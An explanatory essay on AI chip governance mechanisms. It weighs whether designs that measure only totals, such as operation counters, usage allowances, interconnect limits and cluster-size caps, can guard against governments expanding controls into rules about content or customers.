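# Limiting what AI chip governance mechanisms can observe as a guard against scope expansion

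## AI chip controls and the worry that their purpose will expand

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which consists mostly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No single chip could train a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers join many chips into a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a company at the frontier might use. The links that carry data between chips are called the interconnect. Each chip repeatedly needs results from the others during training, so the bandwidth of these links limits how well many chips can work as one.

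Governments have taken an interest in these chips because they are one of the few physical inputs to AI development. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it across a border in seconds, but chips have to be manufactured, and only a few companies lead the trade: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and a handful of others in fabrication equipment. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect the chips in phones and washing machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty mechanisms, describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. This means that outsiders can find the buildings and electricity a large training run needs, a state can withhold chips from a buyer, and the number of operations gives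 a rough measure of what a model can do.

Export controls are the main AI chip controls so far. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have continued to evade the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Export rules are hard to enforce once a chip has left the seller. This has led to proposals for chip mechanisms, which are features in a chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's own control functions) that report on or restrict how the owner uses the chip. The literature mostly calls them "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

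### Function creep

Advocates of chip mechanisms have tended to present adaptability as an advantage. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that officials could roll out a change in export rules as a software update. It raised the possibility of controls on particular end uses and end users "if desired", and noted that the features, once mandatory, "need not be used immediately". O'Gara and colleagues likewise want to give policymakers options. They argue that nobody today can foresee which uses will be desirable, and that hardware takes too long to change for research to wait until the need is obvious.

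That argument is reasonable, but it also describes roughly what someone who distrusts the next government would fear. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra makes this objection and calls the danger function creep. Her example is face recognition, which police can adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. She argues that effective chip controls would make it possible, and perhaps easy, for a government to monitor and shut down any computing it finds inconvenient.

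The term "function creep" is older than AI chips. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but no paper had examined the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. A "transformative" change is a change in kind, so a database that only doubles in size does not qualify. The change must also be "imperceptible" because systems take on new purposes all the time, and people often call that innovation. For Koops, it is creep when the people involved do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs discussing. Suppose a legislature built a control to catch smugglers and now wants to use it on domestic AI developers. If it says so openly, explains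 why and debates the change, the new use is not function creep under Koops's definition.

In practice the line is blurry, as Swedish surveillance law shows. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) traces half a century of its history. An act from the early 1970s let the authorities tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport. The taps required a court order and usually affected no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s a parliamentary committee considered going further but called new exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 a new act gave the security service much wider preventive powers, and the government defended it by citing the 1970s act as a precedent. In 2012 another act gave the agencies access to historical phone metadata, including past locations, and let them authorise this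 themselves instead of going to a court.

Every step was a published law, but the government presented each one as routine, so the change in kind went unacknowledged. The same essay distinguishes scope creep from what it calls safeguard rollbacks, where the purpose stays roughly the same but the limits around it weaken, often through technical clauses that few people read. A meter in a chip could lead to either, since officials might use its readings for a new purpose or demand more detailed readings for the original one.

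Scope expansion, broadly defined, means using a control for purposes beyond the one that justified it. This includes both the Swedish pattern and changes that are argued for openly. A guard against scope expansion has to work in both cases, because open debate does little to help a developer whose work a new government wants to stop.

The usual remedy is procedural. Kornweitz reports in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that Koops wants people to assess regularly how a system functions and, if its function has expanded, to justify the change or soften it. Kornweitz doubts that this solves the problem. He thinks repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems, which their makers build to be flexible, and that agencies with broad security mandates can override purpose limits anyway. He is just as sceptical of attempts to write the purpose into the design. But if promises and reviews are weak,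 a limit that does not rely on anybody's continued good behaviour is obviously attractive.

### Quantity, content and customers

What a limit of that kind could protect depends on the sort of rule that a later government might want to enforce.

A quantity rule concerns how much computing someone does or how many chips they join together. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration issued in 2023 and its successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking. A cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach the EU threshold in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, if it could sustain that speed, but real clusters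 run slower.

A content rule concerns what the chips compute, meaning which model, which data or which kind of task. The same executive order included one, which required developers to report models trained on biological sequence data above a certain amount of computation. CNAS identifies it as a rule that might one day require on-chip verification. The computation threshold is a quantity rule, which a counter could check. A counter couldn't identify the type of data, because a multiplication is one operation whether the numbers encode a genome or ordinary text.

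A customer rule concerns who may use the computing power. The revoked order, for example, also called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

The proposed guard against scope expansion is a totals-only design, a chip mechanism that can measure aggregate quantities, such as operations performed, interconnect bandwidth or the number of chips in a cluster, but cannot access customer identity, data or weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The hope is that such a mechanism can be used for quantity rules but not for the other two kinds.

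### Why a missing sensor might bind a government

Any control involves observing something, deciding whether it breaks the rule and enforcing the decision. In a car with a speed limiter, a sensor reads the speed, a circuit compares it with the maximum, and the engine computer holds back the power. All three steps happen inside the car, but some controls leave the decision to an outside party. CNAS describes an operating licence for AI chips, a key without which the chip will not run. The manufacturer or a regulator periodically decides whether to renew the key, and the chip enforces that decision.

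The case for totals-only designs starts from the premise that a device cannot enforce a rule about something it cannot detect. For example, a car's speed limiter that senses only speed cannot stop people from driving to a demonstration, whatever the law requires, because it has no information about the car's destination. If that is right, a government that installs a totals-only mechanism binds its successors in a way that a promise does not. A later government could repeal a statute quickly, but to add a sensor it would have to get a new chip designed and made, then wait for the new chips to replace those already installed. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms, followed by about four more years before they are widespread.

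The delay is valuable in itself, and so is the visibility, because a programme to refit the world's data centres is hard to pass off as a minor adjustment. With the sensor removed, the purpose could still change, but not "imperceptibly", to use Koops's term, and only after the kind of debate that the Swedish public largely missed.

Surden (2007) argues in *Structural Rights in Privacy* that a physical obstacle can protect people as a legal right does. The paper starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's view that a person has a negative right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something to them. A legal duty is only one way of getting people to refrain, and fences, encryption and inconvenience also work. For example, court files used to contain social security numbers and financial details that anyone was free to look up, but the effort of going to the records office,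 making requests to the clerk and searching thousands of pages of paper protected the people in those files. Surden calls barriers built on purpose explicit structural constraints, and those that merely follow from the state of technology latent structural constraints.

Such barriers have one advantage over law, which is that they are hard to violate and need no one to enforce them. A driver can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but a car capped at 100 miles per hour cannot go faster, even with no police around. Surden calls these properties low violability and self-enforcement, and thinks they suit privacy especially well because the aim there is usually to prevent intrusions, not just make them less frequent. A totals-only chip places one such constraint on its owner, through the mechanism, and another on the government, through the missing sensor.

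The weakness of structural constraints is that they tend to fail all at once. When courts put their records online, people lost a protection they had relied on for generations, even though no one had repealed a law. A totals-only design leaves out the circuitry that could read data, which is a deliberate barrier that someone would have to act to remove. But it also relies on the difficulty of working out from the totals what a cluster is doing, a latent constraint that lasts only as long as the analysis stays hard. Surden suggests backing up a latent constraint with a law before technology erodes the constraint.

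A more direct problem is that the claim is false if taken literally. Kornweitz recounts a well-known study of an algorithm that assigned health-risk scores to patients. Race was not among its variables, but it used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. A device can therefore act on a fact outside its inputs if the inputs track that fact closely enough. The operating licence raises another problem, because a chip that only waits for a renewal does not need to detect anything about its user. The official who grants or withholds the renewal can base that decision on anything officials know.

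The narrower, defensible claim is that a device measuring only totals cannot by itself apply rules about content or customers. This holds if the totals are a poor guide to content and customers, and if nobody with better information controls the device's enforcing step. Under those conditions, the limit is still worth having.

### Where chip mechanisms stand in late 2026

CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the security hardware needed for AI chip controls. Their makers had added it for other reasons, such as keeping unauthorised apps off phones. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates that kind of monitoring as deployable now.

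Companies are starting to check the location of AI chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips would have to prove where the hardware is. The software for this, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server telemetry and communication delays to determine whether a chip is at an authorised site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that Congress was considering including its own location requirement, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill.

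The mechanisms that would count operations and enforce a limit on them are much further off. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The guarantee processor, a separate processor that would sit beside an AI chip, monitor it and check or enforce rules, is in the same category. Totals-only mechanisms exist only as designs for now. The mechanism that Nvidia has made compulsory observes a chip's location rather than a total, and it serves export controls, which are largely rules about who may have the chips.

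## How a chip can measure only totals

AI chips already measure totals. According to Ansari, an Nvidia H100 tracks its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw, and traffic over NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between neighbouring chips) and PCIe (the ordinary link between a chip and the rest of its server) while it runs. These performance counters contain no part of a model and no customer data.

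The harder problem is producing a total that a regulator can trust when the chip's owner would prefer a lower one, and then setting a limit on it. Designers have proposed limiting the number of operations a chip performs, the speed of the links between chips, or the size of the cluster.

### Counting operations

Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with privileged access to the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters' values. The H100 also has no sealed log, meaning a record that the owner cannot alter undetected, so an inspector who arrives a month later has to trust the owner's account of the readings. Ansari therefore considers repurposed counters the weakest kind of meter against an adversary. They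 are also the cheapest, and he thinks they could support domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter records clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a protected module on the chip signs the reading with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way. But the signature cannot show that the meter counted correctly, or that the owner has handed over the readings from every chip. An owner could spread a job over several data centres and report only some of them, and the signatures would still be valid.

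*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a mechanism could take its count from performance counters, estimate it from power use, or scan the code that the chip executes. Scanning the code would reveal much more than a total, including what kind of work the chip is doing, so a totals-only design would have to rely on counters and power use.

Monfared and colleagues explore a way to measure a chip's use without trusting the chip's own readings. An outside party sends the chip a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication generated from a fresh random number, and times the reply. A chip that is busy with other work replies late, so the delay roughly indicates how heavily the owner is using it. Matrix multiplication makes a good puzzle because it accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. The method needs no access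 to weights or data, but it produces statistical evidence of use instead of a count, and the puzzles use electricity and computing time.

A meter restricts a chip's use only if something enforces a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes FLOP caps, under which a chip shuts down or blocks further operations once it reaches a preset total. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed circuit design for something similar, with thousands of small security blocks scattered across each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential component, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right, and stores a number called the usage allowance.

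The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use. If that party approves, it signs a licence valid only for that random number and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

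This is a renewable licence, like the operating licence CNAS described, and it runs out after a certain amount of work. The random number stops the owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new 128-bit number matching an old one would be about 10^-25.

The blocks take up little room. Checking a signature needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add defences against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or deduce secrets from its power use. Even if the blocks doubled in size, they would use only about 1% of the chip's transistors.

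The design uses many blocks for security. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who is sceptical of these proposals, compares chips that check licences to digital rights management, the technology publishers use to stop people copying films and games. He warns that if every chip shares one software flaw, an attacker could use it to defeat them all with little effort. Petrie's design makes this harder, because the check happens in hardware and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the logic beside them. Designers could also mix several types of block, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. They would still have to make sure that every useful path through the chip passes through a block. The signing keys are another weak point, because anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently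 disable the chips.

As a meter, the design is crude. A block in an adder counts additions and a block in a switch counts packets of data, so the allowance tracks how hard the chip has worked and not the exact number of FLOP. For a totals-only mechanism that is no great loss. The licensing process only requires the chip to send out random numbers, and the authority can estimate usage from how often the chip needs a new licence. (It can also refuse the licence for reasons unrelated to usage, which is a separate problem.)

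Per-chip counts can also be the same for one enormous training run and a thousand small jobs. The EU's threshold applies to a single model, so someone would have to work out which operations went into each model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists task splitting as a remaining way around FLOP caps.

### Slowing the links between chips

An interconnect limit restricts how fast a chip can exchange data with distant chips, but not how much it can compute. Links run at full speed inside a group of chips, often called a pod, while traffic across the pod's boundary has to stay below a very low rate. To enforce this, the mechanism has to count the bytes that cross the boundary and hold back any excess.

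This can restrict training without stopping people from using finished models, because training involves far more communication. Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on different batches of data. After each step, the copies have to combine their gradients, which are proposed corrections to the model's weights, with one for every weight. Copies that only answer users' questions don't need to communicate with each other.

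*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has to send and receive about 1.34 terabytes at every step, or over 200 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips serving users at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

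They also built a prototype with four Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in two servers. Their software recorded how much traffic passed between the servers and how fast, but not what it contained. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s and text generation about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at around 0.7 MB/s, which leaves little margin below their proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded that limit.

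Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade their own mechanism with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the software easily detected.

That result depends heavily on where the limit is set. Ansari describes a proposal, which came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to restrict traffic outside a pod to less than 1 GB/s. That is a thousand times the prototype's limit, and the DiLoCo spikes would have stayed below it. It is still far below the speed of the H100's NVLink connection, which runs at 450 GB/s in each direction according to *gpu network constants*, a personal page of hardware specifications.

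*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats chips as networked if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or about 3.1 GB/s. Even the prototype's ordinary training runs averaged less than that, but they were very small, and the draft also covers chips that are in the same place or that their owners have networked to work together.

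The period over which the mechanism measures traffic matters just as much. At a strict 1 MB/s, sending the 100 gigabytes from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours, and sending the 10 terabytes from ordinary training would take nearly four months. But loading DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight would take over two weeks, which no company serving customers would accept.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, suggest getting around this by averaging the limit over several days. Honest users could then move data quickly at the beginning and end of a job, as long as they didn't keep it up. But averaging also opens a gap for training methods that communicate rarely and in bulk, because an average of 1 MB/s over three days allows a single burst of about 260 gigabytes, more than twice what the entire DiLoCo run sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that model loading is a one-way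 transfer, unlike training, so checking the direction of the traffic could narrow the gap. They also raise the option of sending the weights through a trusted server that checks them first, but then the system would no longer measure only totals.

Better training methods are the main long-term threat to interconnect limits. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether a limit would stop reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and learns from the results, because most of that work looks like ordinary use. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights also need less traffic.

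They acknowledge a more basic weakness in their prototype. The monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner can falsify its reports. They also list as a drawback that an interconnect limit does not reveal which of two models a company is serving to users, but this is an advantage for anyone worried about scope expansion.

### Limiting the size of a cluster

An interconnect limit has to define which chips may connect to each other at high speed. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a "Fixed Set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, chips are assembled into a pod in advance, and each is authorised to connect at high speed only to others in the same pod. The chips test for altered firmware or extra connections, and a chip that fails stops working. But chips in large clusters break fairly often, and a completely fixed set has no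 room for replacements.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change the cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. Encryption could enforce the limit, since a chip without the right key can't use the data it receives. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its PCIe link, but its NVLink connections would probably need them too.

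Petrie and colleagues adapt the Fixed Set to flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) designs, in which a guarantee processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and controls everything that goes in or out. By default, the chips communicate with each other only very slowly. To form a cluster, a user specifies which chips should belong to it. The guarantee processors check that their member lists match and that the chips' combined speed, in FLOP/s, is below the limit. They then allow fast communication within the cluster and keep outside traffic slow. Backups can leave at full speed if the processors encrypt them so that only the same cluster can read them.

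Petrie and colleagues intend this as a minimal rule for small users. Most of the other rules they discuss would require users to describe their work in a form that the guarantee processor can analyse, which may be difficult and needlessly restrictive. Clusters below the limit could be exempt from those rules, which the interim report says could create a "desirable safeguard against overreach". The exemption would protect only small clusters. If the limit were 256 chips, a university laboratory with 64 would not have to follow any content rules, but a company with 100,000 working together would have to follow whatever rules the firmware contained.

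The limit has to be low enough that nobody could feasibly combine many exempt clusters for a dangerous training run. Petrie and colleagues recommend a safety margin, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. They also suggest considering how many chips without the mechanism are already in circulation. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain size from those chips, setting the limit for new chips below that size achieves little.

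A cluster limit can fail even if most of the chips are secure. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a few devices could use them as a bridge to pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Data could also travel over the PCIe link to a server's main processor and from there to other chips, although this would slow down training. Petrie's security blocks don't have this problem, because breaking into one chip doesn't help unlock another.

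### How long a small cluster would take

Suppose a rule limits clusters to 256 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and 40% of top speed is a reasonable assumption for a real training run. The cluster's speed is then

256 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would need

10^25 ÷ (1.02 × 10^17) ≈ 9.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 3.1 years. That doesn't make the training run impossible, but the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

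The table repeats the calculation for other clusters, using the 16-bit speeds from *gpu network constants*: 0.312 × 10^15 FLOP/s for an A100, 0.989 × 10^15 for an H100 and 2.5 × 10^15 for each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

| Chips in the cluster | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 159 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| 256 | 9.9 years | 3.1 years | 15 months |
| 1,024 | 2.5 years | 9 months | 3.7 months |
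| 100,000 | 9 days | 3 days | 28 hours |

The draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s or the equivalent. A cluster of that size would need half a century, while 100,000 H100s would need about three days if they could sustain the same 40%.

Doubling either the number of chips or their speed halves the time a computation takes. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser with every new generation. For example, 256 GB200 chips would finish in well under half the time 256 H100s need. This is a good reason to check total FLOP/s, as Petrie and colleagues propose, instead of counting chips.

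Even a limit in FLOP/s has to specify the kind of operation. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who could train at the lower precision would need only about 1.6 years with 256 chips. US export controls account for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 either way (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8).

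The calculation also assumes that the cluster works alone. If a developer could link twelve clusters of 256 H100s with no loss of speed, the training run would take about three months. The effectiveness of a limit on cluster size therefore depends on how well traffic between clusters is restricted.

### What each design needs to know

The table lists the information each design needs and Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it yet. "Requires R&D", his rating for on-chip metering, falls between them.

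| Design | What it must know | What it need never know | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed operation counter | Number of operations or clock cycles; the chip's own signing key | Weights, data, type of task, customer | Requires R&D |
| Usage allowance | Operations performed by each block; whether the licence matches the current random number | Weights, data, type of task, customer, other chips in the cluster | Requires R&D |
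| Interconnect limit | Which links cross the boundary; bytes sent and time elapsed | Contents of the traffic, operations performed, customer | Speculative inside the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
| Cluster-size limit | Identities of the member chips; their number or total FLOP/s; traffic across the boundary | Weights, data, type of task, customer | Speculative inside the chip; near-term in outside equipment |

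Some evidence already supports the ratings for outside equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their prototype in July, three months after Ansari's survey, and estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. They also mention another 2026 prototype, by Amodo, that limits bandwidth with separate network processors. Neither prototype puts the limit inside the AI chip, where it would be harder for the owner to remove.

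Treaty proposals rely heavily on this immature technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five restricted bandwidth or latency, while only two limited the speed or precision of a chip's calculations.

Some proposed features would need more information than the table lists. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could lift the cluster limit for a workload that a regulator has signed, such as running a model known to be safe. The processor would then need information about the workload's content to recognise it. A totals-only version would have to omit this exception.

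A rule can require less data without changing what the hardware can access. Enforcing a cluster-size limit takes only a membership list, a total speed and a count of traffic, but the guarantee processor that enforces it would still have access to all the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip.

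## Limiting what the mechanism sees and limiting what it reports

The guarantee processor's designers call it privacy-preserving despite this access, and in one sense it is. But people use the term for three different arrangements, only one of which is a totals-only design.

With a no-access limit, the mechanism has no connection to the data. For example, a counter wired only to the chip's clock can't disclose a customer's documents because it never receives them.

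With a narrow-output limit, the mechanism reads the data but releases only a small result, such as a statement that a model took fewer than 10^25 FLOP to train.

A policy limit is a law, contract or setting that restricts what the mechanism releases, even though it could release more. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses keeping detailed logs with the chip's owner unless there is an incident, like the black box on an aeroplane, or letting regulators open them only after a delay. In both cases the information exists, and the protection is a rule about who may look at it and when.

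A regulator who receives one number a month can't tell from it whether the mechanism has no access to other data, has access but is built to report only that number, or is limited only by policy. The difference affects how hard it is to expand what the mechanism does. If a later government wanted a content rule, it would have to replace hardware to get past a no-access limit. Getting past a narrow-output limit would require only new code, and a policy limit perhaps only a new instruction.

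### How the interlock works

The flexHEG proposals are the most developed example of a narrow-output limit. In the version that *Technical Options* examines most closely, a component called an interlock sits on the AI chip's main data path. All data and instructions must pass through the interlock to enter the chip, and the guarantee processor can read them as they pass.

The designers put the interlock where the guarantee processor can follow data as it moves between chips, because this shows how the chips' work fits together. Viewed alone, a chip helping to train an enormous model and a chip doing a small job on its own can both look as if they are just multiplying matrices. The interlock also lets the processor follow the data without relying on the AI chip's own reports of its activity.

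One candidate for the job is the network interface controller, the card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards handle up to 800 gigabits per second, already contain processors and encryption circuits, and can read the AI chip's memory directly. The guarantee processors would encrypt data before it left the enclosure, so somebody tapping the cables could not read it. But the processors set up the encryption keys themselves, so the encryption would not prevent them from reading the data.

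*Technical Options* lists five sources of information that a guarantee processor could use. Only some of them would fit a totals-only design.

| Source | What it can show | Would it fit a totals-only design? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip's memory | The state of the work, including weights and evidence of the model's architecture | No |
| Instructions sent to the chip | What kind of work the chip is doing | No |
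| Traffic between chips | How a large job fits together, and the data itself | Only as a count of bytes |
| Performance counters | FLOP, memory accesses and use of the links | Yes |
| Power use | How hard the chip is working, and sometimes on what | Yes, but detailed readings reveal more |

The same work's scheme for counting the FLOP behind a particular model shows how the processor uses all this access to produce only a small claim. When a chip powers on, its interlock generates a new identifier and sets a counter to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log listing every chip that contributed to the data and how many FLOP each performed. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip.

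Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the system from counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's work, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. The merged log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

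The finished log still reveals how many chips the developer used and how heavily each was used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guarantee processors could remove those details. If three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the processors would calculate the total, 9 × 10^24, and replace it with the claim that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. They would sign that claim, and the owner could show it to a regulator without revealing anything else.

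A developer could evade the limit by training a model up to it, copying the weights out, and loading them again as "external data" with the counter back at zero. *Technical Options* suggests making new data wait before the chips can use it. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 through repeated restarts. The other suggestion is for an auditor to inspect the data and confirm that humans produced it. People would then have to look at content to enforce a rule about quantity, because the rule applies to a model instead of a chip.

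### What one bit can enforce

Let *x* stand for everything that passes through the interlocks during a job. A rule is then a function *f*, where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the job complies and 0 if it doesn't. If the guarantee processor reveals only *f*(*x*), an outsider learns at most one bit from each check, even if *x* is many terabytes.

For a quantity rule, *f* adds up operations and compares the sum with a threshold. But a one-bit output doesn't restrict what *f* can examine. Someone could replace *f* with a function that searches the training data for genetic sequences, or for the works of a banned novelist, and the output would still be one bit. If the processor can also block the job, it doesn't need to report anything. The government could then prevent anyone from training a model on the novelist's work without ever seeing the work itself.

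Narrow reporting protects secrecy, but it doesn't by itself limit scope, because a guarantee processor behind an interlock can enforce any content rule it can compute.

Petrie and colleagues write that if a device can check a claim privately, it can probably enforce a rule about the same thing. Their examples include rules about training data, training methods and the safeguards a developer must have in place when running a model. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, suggest that the hardware could confirm that a developer hadn't trained a model on data relevant to biological weapons. Many people would welcome that rule, but it restricts the content of training data, and the device would need the same access to enforce a much worse content rule.

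In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) makes a similar proposal for private chat services, where the company cannot read its users' conversations. Safety classifiers would scan every message inside the protected system and pass anything suspicious to a second private system, which would decide what to do. Users could prove that they were old enough without revealing who they were. She offers this as a way to prevent misuse without mass surveillance, and her argument on that point is sound. The design also shows that a system can enforce rules about content and customers without any person seeing either.

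Even the secrecy depends on how many questions an authority can ask. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between just over a million possibilities (2^20). An official who could keep choosing new questions about the same training run might eventually learn a good deal about it.

The qualification "that it can compute" excludes some rules. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip being used to search for flaws in a computer system can't determine whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Rice's theorem also rules out any general procedure for determining from a program's code alone whether it will behave in a given way. *Technical Options* notes that a guarantee processor can avoid this problem by recording the operations that the chips actually perform. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the record would grow by about 1 gigabyte per second, so the processors would have to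 share the analysis.

A guarantee processor is also much weaker than the chip it monitors, which limits the rules it can check, but this protection may not last. *Technical Options* raises the possibility of a large language model reviewing the activity logs, perhaps on the same AI chips it is checking. A chip could then check more rules as language models improve.

The technical difficulties also matter less to a government that doesn't mind making mistakes. The designers want checks that rarely block legitimate work and that a determined state can't fool, and such checks are very hard to build. A censor might accept a crude classifier that also blocks a lot of innocent work. The crudest version needs no classifier, because the processor could refuse every workload that an authority hasn't signed. This would reverse the exemption for signed workloads that Petrie and colleagues suggest, and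 it would take very little extra computation.

### Open rules that never report home

The original version of the idea offers a better answer than narrow reporting. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, David Dalrymple envisaged devices that would enforce a published set of rules entirely by themselves. The devices would send no information to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that nobody could later require the devices to send information to an authority.

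This would prevent some serious abuses. If every chip applies the same rules and nobody knows who owns which chip, an official can't quietly switch off a particular newspaper's computers. Because the code is open, engineers and journalists could read a new content rule and object to it. Any change would therefore be much less "imperceptible", in the terms of Koops's definition of function creep.

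People can read a rule and still be unable to escape it. A device could enforce a ban on training with certain texts without singling anyone out, sending reports or contacting anyone. Guarding against scope expansion therefore relies heavily on the restrictions on future rules.

Petrie and colleagues think those restrictions are probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to invent a formal language for writing rules and define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" precisely within it. A bottom layer of firmware would then have to enforce those definitions, and nobody could update that layer, even to fix a mistake. They also see little guarantee that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to limit that power. The anonymity would also be hard to preserve, because inspectors would probably need to examine early devices for tampering, which would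 require a register of owners and locations.

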